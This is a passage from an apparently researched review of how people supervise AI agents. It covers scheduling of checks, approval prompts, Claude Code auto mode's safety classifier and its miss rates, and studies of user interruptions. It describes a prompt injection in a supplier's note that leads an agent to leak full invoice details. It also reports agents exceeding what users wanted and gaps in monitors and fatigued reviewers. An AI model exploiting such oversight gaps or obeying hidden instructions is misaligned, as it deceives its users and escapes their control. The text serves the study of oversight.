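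An agent's questions help only if the user can answer them. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as the neckline or the material, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. All 25 needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation.

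Saracay and colleagues counted any preference that participants wrote down, so the study can't show whether those preferences would last or lead to a sweater they liked. It does show that asking people for their preferences is sometimes not enough. But an agent could show examples before it starts work, so the result supports better preparation as much as checking during the run.

Other choices are unknown to everyone at the start. The agent can't ask which daily price to use until it discovers that the price varies by date, and it has no reason to suggest other restaurants until the first one's website fails. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that many of an agent's assumptions arise at points that nobody can predict during planning. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that users in preliminary research struggled to state their preferences clearly.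 The agent therefore made decisions for them, which they noticed and questioned only after it had carried them out.

Where planning ends and execution begins depends partly on the agent's design, though. An agent that looked at the aquarium's website before asking its questions could mention that the price varies before it calculated anything. The Plan Mode that Kumar and colleagues built also lets users run a plan up to a chosen step and inspect the partial result, so they can react to it while changes are still easy to make.

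Questions at the start should help most with requirements that the user knows but has forgotten to mention. They should help less with preferences that need examples, and hardly at all when she lowers her standard because she is tired. Nobody has counted how often each kind of change occurs, so the claim that good questions would remove most drift is still untested. (Whether changing goals make human review permanent is a matter for the section "Which reasons for checking remain as models improve".)

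### Scoring a moving goal

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for agents assume each task has one correct answer. When several answers were reasonable in the tasks they used, the benchmark's answer followed the easiest path. For example, the answer to a question about shipping prices was based on a non-residential address, because a residential one would have required ticking a box.

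A fixed answer key can't score a user whose goal has moved. If she orders a pizza and then adds fries, the key marks a cart with both as wrong and a cart with only the pizza as right. Measures of her judgement go wrong too. Suppose she judges 100 finished runs and makes no mistakes by the standard she holds at the time. By the experimenter's key, 60 runs are correct and 40 are wrong, but her standard has moved enough to reverse the verdict on ten of each. The experimenter would record a false alarm rate of 17% (10 of 60) and a hit rate of 75% (30 of 40). (These figures are invented.)

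In their live study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted the marking to each participant's changes. If a participant changed the task after the agent had given its final answer, the researchers scored the two versions separately. This is fairer to users, but it requires a researcher to decide which changes count. If every change counted, a user could turn any failure into a success by lowering her standard.

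Some newer benchmarks deliberately change the goal during the task. In an example from *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a web agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when a new instruction gives a different starting point. The correct answer changes, so the agent has to recalculate from the new starting point. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) reports that every method tested succeeded less often when the user's intent shifted during the task.

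In these tests, a script determines what the user wants and when that changes. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) assumes that the user announces the change as soon as the agent first reports back and mostly adds requirements, such as new features for a chair she still wants. Real users may instead lower their standard, or change it without telling the agent.

Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who can't use a preference until the agent has helped them form it. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences from the start. When it had to draw them out over five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. The benchmark doesn't test changes of mind, because each simulated shopper has one fixed target and never revises a preference once she has formed it.

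To measure how well people judge a run while their standard changes, an experimenter could record the standard before the run and at every check, ask participants to judge the same work by their original and current standards, and ask what made them change it. The experimenter could also have participants rate the same item more than once, as Zhang and colleagues did with an idea. They had tuned an AI system to participants' first ratings so that it would select better ideas for the second round, and the apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. A study of agents could show participants one unchanged line of an expense sheet at every check. If a participant accepts the line at one check and rejects it at the next, a change in the work on that line can't be the reason, and the experimenter can ask why she changed her judgement.

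## When a check is worth its cost

Every look at the expense sheet takes the user some time, and every error she leaves in it may take up more of her time later. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, seven of the eight participants disliked having to wait until the end to check. One of the eight also said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. The researchers therefore built a model to find the schedule of checks expected to take the least time overall. The model assumes that the user's standard stays fixed.

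### The scheduling model

In the model, a run is a list of N steps. After each step, the work is correct if the agent has carried out every step so far correctly, and incorrect otherwise. The scheduling software has no information about which it is, except that the work was correct when the user last approved it. At each point, the software can either let the agent carry out the next step or prompt the user to check the work. After the last step, it always prompts the user to check.

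If the user finds the work correct, the run continues. If she finds it incorrect, she goes through the rest of the CDCR sequence (diagnosis, correction and redo), but starts looking for the error at the last approved step instead of the beginning.

Let T[i,j] be the expected time to finish the task if she last approved step i and will next check after step j. Let V[j] be the expected time remaining once she has approved step j, assuming the best schedule from then on. V[j] is therefore the smallest value of T[j,k] over all later steps k, and V[N] is zero. Then

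Suppose a user has confirmed an agent's work up to step i and next checks it at step j. The expected time to finish the task from step i is then T[i,j] = time to confirm step j + P(steps i+1 to j all correct) × V[j] + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to inspect steps i+1 to m + time to correct step m + time to redo steps m to j + V[m−1]), where V[k] is the expected time remaining once the work is confirmed up to step k, and the sum runs over m from i+1 to j. If every step since the last check is correct, the check takes only the time to confirm step j. If there is an error, the user must also inspect the steps up to the first error and correct it, and the steps from there to j must be redone.

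The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. If each step has the same reliability p, the first error is at step m with probability pᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ × (1 − p). The sum includes V[m−1] because the redone steps can go wrong again, so she has to check them again.

A dynamic program solves this by working backwards from just before the last step, where the only possible check is the one at the end. It then uses the value it has just calculated to find the best next check from one step earlier, and continues back to the start. This produces a list of the best next check for each step she might have approved last. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the program can recalculate the schedule for the remaining steps.

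The model makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that the task has a clear right answer, and that an error persists until the user corrects it and makes all later work incorrect. It also assumes that the user doesn't know the task well enough to jump straight to the likely error. The most important assumption is that she correctly judges every state she inspects. The program also needs figures for the agent's reliability and how long each activity takes.

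### Two receipts, then twelve

Suppose the agent has only two receipts to enter. A confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step during diagnosis takes 3, and redoing one step takes 10. The example leaves out the first execution, which takes the same time under any schedule, and the time to give a correction, which the user needs for every error no matter when she finds it.

The calculation starts with the second receipt. If the first is already approved and reliability is 0.9, the expected remaining time is

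T[1,2] = 10 + 0.1 × (3 + 10 + T[1,2]), so T[1,2] = 11.3 / 0.9 = 12.6 seconds.

If she checks only at the end, the first error may be at either receipt:

T[0,2] = 10 + 0.1 × (3 + 20 + T[0,2]) + 0.09 × (6 + 10 + 12.6), so T[0,2] = 16.5 seconds.

If she always checks after each receipt, the expected time Z is

Z = 10 + 0.9 × 12.6 + 0.1 × (3 + 10 + Z), so Z = 25.1 seconds.

At a reliability of 0.5, checking each receipt becomes slightly quicker. The two schedules take the same time at about 0.54, so on this short task the extra check saves time only if the agent gets nearly half its steps wrong.

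On a longer task, intermediate checks save time even when reliability is much higher. The last row of the table applies the same recursion and times to the full sheet of twelve receipts, with the reliability of 0.91 used in earlier sections.

| Task | Reliability per step | Check only at the end | Check after every step | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two receipts | 0.9 | 16.5 s | 25.1 s | Check at the end |
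| Two receipts | 0.5 | 67.5 s | 66.0 s | Check after every step |
| Twelve receipts | 0.91 | 116 s | 147 s | Check after receipts 4, 8 and 12 (78 s) |

The best schedule for the full sheet takes about two-thirds as long as a single check at the end and about half as long as checking every receipt. If she finds an error, the schedule shifts. For example, if the first error is at the third receipt, her next check comes after the sixth.

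Computer scientists have a rule of thumb for a similar problem, in which a "silent" error corrupts a long calculation without stopping it. *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2015) gives the best interval between saves as roughly √(μ × (S + K)) for a computer that verifies its work before each save, where μ is the average time between errors, S the time to save and K the time to verify. If each receipt takes 10 seconds, the expense agent makes an error about every 111 seconds. If a check also takes 10 seconds and saving takes no time, the formula gives an interval of 33 seconds, or about three receipts. That is close to the four in the table, although the formula assumes that errors are rare and that the computer goes back to its last saved copy after each one. It also implies that if a check takes four times as long,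 the interval should only double.

### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule on 48 people from a university community, in sessions of about 15 minutes. Participants monitored simulated runs in which an agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 or cooked in Overcooked in 16. At each check they inspected prepared screenshots, and between checks they saw a notice that the agent was working. They monitored each kind of task twice with different content, once with the model's schedule and once with a check only at the end. Both runs had an error in the same place. A seventh trial had no error.

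| Task | Average time, check at the end | Average time, model's schedule | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 273 s | 225 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 233 s | 216 s | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 314 s | 265 s | 15.6% |
| Overall | 265 s | 229 s | 13.5% |

The time saved depended mostly on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. If an early error goes unnoticed until the end, the agent has to redo almost the whole task. A late error leaves little to redo under either schedule, and the earlier checks take time without finding anything.

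The agent's execution took up 78% of the time in a trial, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. Intermediate checks reduced the time spent redoing steps by 22% and diagnosis time by 17%. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because participants had fewer new steps to look at.

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks, 7 preferred a check at the end and 2 had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that intermediate checks disrupted their work, though participants had no other work to do while they waited.

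The average time saved probably overstates what users would gain. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, and the paired comparison seems to include only those six. The researchers' reliability estimates imply that about a third of runs on these tasks would have no error. Intermediate checks can only add time to those runs. If the checks added 15 seconds to each error-free run (an invented figure), the average saving over all runs would fall from 36 seconds to about 19. Frequent errors may also have kept participants more alert than users whose agent usually succeeds.

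The experiment mainly measured time, so it can't show whether people judged the agent more accurately with intermediate checks. In the survey, 81% agreed that the checks reduced errors, but that is only their impression.

The researchers also compared their model's schedule with many random ones in a computer simulation. Schedules with very few or very many checks were slow, while the best random ones were nearly as fast as the model's. When every step is equally reliable, the number of checks therefore seems to matter more than their position. Position matters more when reliability varies. In another simulation, of a 16-step task, the model placed its checks closer together across four consecutive steps with a reliability of only 0.75.

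The model treats waiting as time lost to the user, which makes sense if she sits and watches. A user who does something else and comes back loses less by waiting, but each check interrupts her other work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that people need time to recover from a badly timed interruption. On the twelve-receipt sheet, the best schedule needs an average of 1.8 more checks than checking at the end, counting repeat checks after corrections. If she needed an extra 21 seconds to get back into the task at each check, the schedule's 38-second advantage would disappear, though a schedule with fewer checks might still save some time.

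Self-correction also weakens the case for intermediate checks. In the model, agents never correct their own errors, but Duan and colleagues found that agents corrected about half of them. A user who checks early may spend time fixing something that the agent would soon have fixed.

### When a check misses an error

Participants in the studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed some of the agents' errors, but the model treats a step and everything before it as correct once the user approves it.

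A missed error therefore makes a checkpoint seem safe when it isn't. Suppose the agent enters the wrong hotel bill at the third receipt. After the eighth, the woman notices that the running total doesn't match her card statement. The outcome depends on whether she checked after the fourth receipt and what she decided then.

| What happened after receipt 4 | Where she searches | Time for diagnosis and redo |
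|---|---|---|
| She checked and found the error | Receipts 1 to 3 | 9 s + 20 s = 29 s |
| She did not check | Receipts 1 to 3 | 9 s + 60 s = 69 s |
| She checked and missed the error | Receipts 5 to 8, then 1 to 3 | 21 s + 60 s = 81 s |

In the last case, she spends 10 seconds on the earlier check and then wastes 12 seconds searching receipts that are fine, so she would have been better off without that check. The example also assumes that she soon questions her earlier approval. If she doesn't, she may tell the agent to redo receipts 5 to 8, which would leave the wrong hotel bill in place.

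Missed errors can distort the schedule as well. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimate of the agent's reliability as results come in. If the true error rate is 9% per step and the user catches only 65% of errors, the recorded error rate will be about 6%. The software will then overestimate the agent's reliability and schedule fewer checks.

Intermediate checks are quick because the user reads only the lines added since her last check, but this also means she won't catch an error she missed before. If she read the whole sheet each time, she would have three chances to catch an error in the first four receipts. With a hit rate of 65%, she would miss it all three times in only 4% of cases if the checks were independent. They probably would not be, since a user who misses an error because she doesn't know the rule it breaks will miss it again.

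Shorter intervals can still improve the final result. With a hit rate of 65% and no false alarms, a group of four receipts that she passes is correct with probability 0.86. If she passes all three groups on the first check, the full sheet is correct with probability 0.86³ = 0.64, compared with 0.58 if she passes all twelve receipts in one check. If she reads short lists more carefully and her hit rate rises to 90%, the probability that the full sheet is correct rises to 0.87. The experiment showed that people confirm shorter stretches faster, but it did not show that they catch more errors in them.

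Adding a hit rate to the scheduling model is hard. If the user might approve wrong work, the harm from a missed error depends on when she checks next and whether she catches it then. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2015) faced this problem in *Two-level checkpointing and partial verifications for linear task graphs*, which schedules checks on chains of computing tasks. The computation needed to find the best schedule grew with the fourth power of the number of tasks when checks were perfect and with the sixth power when they could miss errors, so doubling the number of tasks multiplied the computation by 64 instead of 16.

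Both computing studies use quick, imperfect checks along the way and a thorough one before saving anything. Cavelan and colleagues mention a check that takes almost no time and catches about half of all errors. The user could similarly glance at the running total after every few receipts and compare every line with its receipt before submitting the claim. But in the computing models, the thorough check never misses an error, and users rarely have one that good. Comparing amounts with receipts comes close, but it won't reveal that "net" meant something else.

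Keeping earlier versions of the work also helps. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that the latest saved copy may already contain the error, so a computer may need to return to an older one. But without a reliable check, it can't identify the last good copy, and neither can a user with four versions of the same sheet.

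### When shorter intervals do not help

Checking more often gives the user less to inspect each time and limits how far an error can spread. An early check is especially useful if the agent has misread the request, because everything it does afterwards may be wasted. But the evidence of an error may not be visible yet, as in about two thirds of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed.

Users can also become less careful when they check often. In the model, a user's tenth check of the day is as accurate as her first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers tire and start approving everything, so asking them about every action can be less safe than asking about only some. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents, and in 80 of these the agent's actions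 had been approved automatically. The paper attributes this partly to the hundreds of prompts that users would otherwise face in a session. These reports concern approval prompts and include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how many checks on progress a user can do before her attention fades.

Some errors are visible only in the work as a whole. Suppose the woman photographed the same taxi receipt twice, and the agent entered it as receipts 2 and 10. Each line matches its photograph, so she would approve both if she checked the sheet in groups of four. She would notice the duplicate only if she compared lines from different groups.

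Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem with approval prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both permitted, so the user can recognise the violation only if she knows what is in the file.

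Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 simulated requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Two thirds of these violations could be recognised only from earlier steps. Each of the four groups of 20 saw a different display.

| What participants saw | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
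| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the full log, participants approved far fewer forbidden requests than with the short description, but took more than twice as long. Part of the improvement may have come from the reminder of the user's instructions, which the first two displays left out. The difference between the last two displays is uncertain, with an adjusted estimate of a 7.9 percentage point reduction and a 95% credible interval from a 19.7 point reduction to a 3.8 point increase.

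How long a check takes and how accurate it is therefore depend on what the user sees, which matters when scheduling checks. Several quick checks that each show only the latest step could catch fewer of these errors than one longer check that includes the history. However, the experiment didn't compare such schedules, and even with the best display, participants approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests.

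Users may also be unable to see from the final output how the steps relate to each other. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), one agent had to find new reviews but never used the existing ones to identify which were new. Users could see this in a diagram of the finished run, but not in the final output. The diagram helped less when users had to judge whether specific content was correct, and participants still reached a wrong verdict in 8 of 23 sessions.

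### Stakes and actions that can't be undone

The scheduling model measures every error in seconds, so it can leave out a check that the user badly needs. Suppose the expense agent's thirteenth step is to submit the claim. The model always includes a check after the last step, but by then the claim has gone to the finance office. If redoing the submission takes 10 seconds, like any other step, the model gives no particular reason to add a check before the claim is submitted.

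Withdrawing a wrong claim and submitting a new one might more realistically take half an hour. Then, even if the chance that the sheet is wrong is only 1%, submitting it unchecked would lose her 18 seconds on average, which is longer than a 10-second check that catches every error. If she last approved the eighth receipt, the chance that the sheet is wrong is 31%, and the average loss is more than nine minutes.

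Money can be part of the same calculation. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent should ask its user a question when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the effort of giving it. The same reasoning applies to checks. Ignoring false alarms, a check is worthwhile if

P(work is wrong) × hit rate × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose an agent is about to pay 2,000 dollars for a non-refundable hotel booking that has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the user catches 65% of such errors when she checks, a check avoids an expected loss of 13 dollars. A two-minute check is then worthwhile unless she values her time at more than 390 dollars an hour. For a 20-dollar grocery order with the same chance of error, the same check avoids an expected loss of 13 cents, so it would hardly ever be worthwhile.

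Some losses can't be measured by the time it takes to redo the work, and have no obvious price. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of permanently deleting a file and emailing the wrong person. They suggest that future versions of the model include financial, emotional and safety costs, and that designers consider mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears. This is sensible because average reliability is a poor guide to the rare failure that would matter most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that developers can't test every possible sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to judge the agent's actions while it works.

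*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends placing checks before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. The last case matters because the user doesn't bear all the harm. An agent that sends a colleague's medical certificate to the wrong department violates the colleague's privacy, even if the user loses only a minute.

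Participants in the 48-person experiment also wanted more checks on important tasks. One wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final one for adding groceries to a cart. Many participants considered shopping trivial, but the shopping agent was the least reliable of the three agents, with a per-step reliability of 0.875. Intermediate checks on a grocery order could therefore save a lot of time, even though they seemed unnecessary. A check before paying for a trip may be essential even if it saves no time.

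A mandatory check also has to be thorough enough for what is at stake. In the first section's example, the user needed a hit rate of about 97.5% to be 95% sure of a twelve-receipt sheet, and a quick glance before submission won't give her that. She would have to compare every line with its receipt, look for duplicates across the sheet and confirm that the agent is sending the right file to the right office.

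## Who starts a check in practice: the product, the user or the agent

In Zhou and colleagues' model, scheduling software determines when the user should check on the agent. In current products, a check usually starts instead when the product shows an approval prompt before an action, the user interrupts, or the agent stops to ask a question.

The judgement a user has to make depends on who starts the check. If the expense agent's software asks for permission to open the folder of receipts, the woman has to decide whether that action is allowed, which she can do without knowing whether the hotel bill is right. To interrupt the agent herself, she has to suspect that something is wrong, then decide that stopping it is better than waiting for it to correct itself. If the agent asks whether breakfast belongs under lodging or meals, it has identified the decision for her, but she has to know what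 she wants or what her employer requires. Her answer settles that entry but doesn't check the rest of the sheet.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The largest body of evidence on everyday use comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without these prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

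Interruptions also became more common with experience. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company adds that experienced users may have a better sense of when they need to intervene. If so, they lose little by approving fewer actions in advance.

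These figures have other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves. The most experienced users were an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it well before then. The curves may therefore partly reflect which users stayed rather than changes in individual users' behaviour.

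Counting interruptions by turn can also mislead. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long, an unchanged rate of interruptions per minute would explain the whole rise from 5% to 9%. Refusing an action when asked to approve it is also a way of stepping in, so new users may correct the agent just as often as experienced ones. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

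None of these figures shows whether people interrupted at the right moments. Suppose that 10 of every 100 turns contain errors and users interrupt 9 turns. They might have caught nine of the ten errors, or stopped nine good turns and missed every error. Researchers would need to know which turns contained errors to tell the difference. Even then, they could not see what the agent would have done without the interruption, and it might have repaired the error itself. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the sessions and relied on Claude to classify them.

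### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt

Claude's classification of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns gives the most common reasons on each side.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
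| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users therefore sometimes interrupt an agent that they don't think is off track. Some had already got what they needed, and others had changed their minds about what they wanted. Even the largest category includes cases in which the agent lacked information that only the user had.

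Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

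A count of questions also leaves out the choices Claude made without asking, and an agent can ask many good questions but miss the most important one. In the aquarium task, for example, the web agent usually assumed where the family lived instead of asking.

### When the product stops asking

In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of checks that Claude Code starts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would begin in auto mode, in which a separate program reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The program looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. Users who had set a different default kept it. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most Claude apps.

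Part of Anthropic's case is that users approved 97% of permission prompts (93% in its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). It argues that such a high rate suggests many people click without reading, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people read the prompts. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. A careful user refuses all five, along with 25 harmless actions that she would rather do differently. A careless user refuses 30 harmless actions and approves all five dangerous ones. Both users approve 97% of the prompts.

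Users rejected 39% of plans, a much higher share than for prompts. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with because it sets out how the agent has understood the whole task, while a request to run a routine test leaves little to object to. A high rejection rate also doesn't show that users are rejecting the right plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people's trust in a plan was almost unrelated to its quality.

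An experiment provides better evidence of inattention. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode on the same commands. The published totals break down as follows.

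| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers' hit rate was 13.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode. They rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so in this setting, adding a human reviewer after the software would have caught about one in twenty of them.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but people who reach 50 prompts may also be those who click fastest. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. The published results also leave out false alarms, so they don't show how much harmless work each side would have blocked.

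Anthropic's earlier post gives a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the share of harmless actions that the program blocked among 10,000 actions taken during Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The program also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

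To compare manual approval with auto mode in real use, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

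These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of serious harm in an ordinary session. If the system flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions (invented figures), serious harm would be slightly more common with auto mode, at 0.72 cases per 1,000 sessions against 0.63. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

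Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Only two published comparisons, those using the planted commands and the flagged sessions, measured auto mode against human approval. Outside firms also attacked auto mode and tested it with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent read, but they compared it with earlier versions, unguarded agents or a competitor's product. Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests of its own product. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

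Even a perfect version of auto mode would not tell the user whether the agent is on track. Entering 181.40 for a hotel bill of 118.40 is an error, but the action is permitted and reversible. According to Anthropic's earlier post, the program doesn't review edits to files inside the user's project, since the user can inspect those later. The new default therefore handles permissions and leaves the user and the agent to find errors in the work. Anthropic's figures don't show whether having fewer prompts to answer leads users to pay more attention to the work or removes occasions when they would have glanced at it.

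A product could also limit prompts to actions that can't be undone. In the February study, Claude examined nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. Users would then see a prompt about once in 125 actions, rarely enough that they might still read it. This estimate relies on Claude's judgement of single actions, nearly half of them in software engineering. The share could be higher for agents that book travel or send email.

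### When web users step in

Claude Code's logs show that people interrupt the agent, but not what it was doing wrong. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded every action by the agent and the user in 400 live runs. Twenty people each did ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten tasks they chose themselves. The agent, which used GPT-4o, highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let the agent go ahead, pause it or take over.

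The runs were short, averaging about nine steps on the set tasks and seven on the others. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so some of the worst runs may be missing. All the participants were aged 20 to 30 and knew about agents. The results may not carry over to someone supervising an agent for half an hour.

Participants often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or got stuck in a loop. They also stepped in when it went against their preferences. Sometimes it had ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under 100 dollars. At other times the user had left something out, such as the toothpaste brand, and realised this only on seeing the agent's choice. Some participants helped with page elements that the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus, or took over before it could make a mistake they could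 not undo.

Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often and when they intervened, how many steps they took, and whether they then handed control back.

| Pattern | Interventions | Timing | Who continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Few | Late | Mostly the user |
| Hands-on | Many | Fairly late | The user or the agent |
| Hands-off | Few or none | No clear pattern | The agent |
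| Collaborative | Selective | Earlier | Mostly the agent |

The grouping method produces as many groups as the researchers request, and splitting 20 people into four groups leaves an average of only five in each. The patterns are therefore more useful as descriptions of behaviour than as established types of user. They also don't measure how well anyone judged the agent, because a hands-off user may have checked every step and found nothing wrong, or may not have been checking at all.

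Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene. Users intervened at about 37 of the 251 steps in the test data. The best trained model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as always predicting no intervention. It found 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given examples and allowed to reason, found 21 but raised 74 false alarms.

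The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points, but the untrained versions were right on only 24% and 18% of steps, far worse than always predicting no intervention. The test also left out the hands-off participants, who had no interventions to predict.

A model that learns from when users step in also learns not to flag the errors they overlook, such as the plausible ones described in the section "What users look at, and which errors they miss". Making its predictions more accurate would not fix this. Training it to predict when users should step in would require data on which runs were going wrong.

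People nevertheless liked an agent that asked for help only when the model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people, four of them from the original group, rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier version. Guo and colleagues don't report whether its users caught more errors or got better results, and people can like being interrupted less even if they needed some of the missing interruptions.

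### Agents that pause for the user's decision

An agent working on a task may struggle to notice that a decision belongs to the user. In *JarvisBench*, Chen and Chen (2026) therefore used a second program to watch the agent and decide when to involve the user. If this program finds such a decision, it pauses the agent, cancels the next action, asks the user one question and passes the answer to the agent.

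Each task contained a decision that came up only after work had begun, such as a preference, an authorisation or a judgement about what would be acceptable. The breakfast on the hotel bill would be a small example. The agents ran live, but a language model with a fixed profile played the user, so the results don't measure human judgement.

On 20 tasks for a single agent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 out of 100 when the user was unavailable after the first request, and 83.1 with the second program watching. The program asked an average of 0.70 questions per task, a gain of about 34 points per question. Five other working agents gained between 4.9 and 24.7 points with the same program watching. The gain for Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 11.4 to 24.1 points, depending on which of four models did the watching.

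The best watcher averaged 0.70 questions per task over 20 tasks, or 14 questions in total. Every task contained a user decision that it was meant to catch, so it missed at least six.

The gains are also specific to tasks where one answer from the user could substantially improve the result, since Chen and Chen included no others. Their test measures how much a question can help on such tasks, but not how often they arise in ordinary work. The comparison was with an agent whose user had gone away, so it doesn't show that a separate watcher is better than an agent that asks for itself. Real users may also take an hour to reply, or need to see examples before they know their preference, as the sweater shoppers did.

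A user can also start a check by asking the watching program a question. In a second test, Chen and Chen replayed recorded runs and had a simulated user ask how the work was going at about one quarter and three quarters of the way through, with a follow-up question each time. A language model graded each answer on whether the run up to that point supported it. The best model's answers scored 96.3 out of 100 and the weakest model's scored 82.5. No person had to decide whether to let the run continue, so it is unknown whether such answers improve that decision or only make people more confident, as the new display in the Magentic-UI study seemed to do.

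### Too late to step in

Letting an agent run and interrupting when necessary works only if the user can see the problem in time to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 kinds of failure in the interaction between people and AI systems. In 60 of the incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a real opportunity to stop the action before it took effect.

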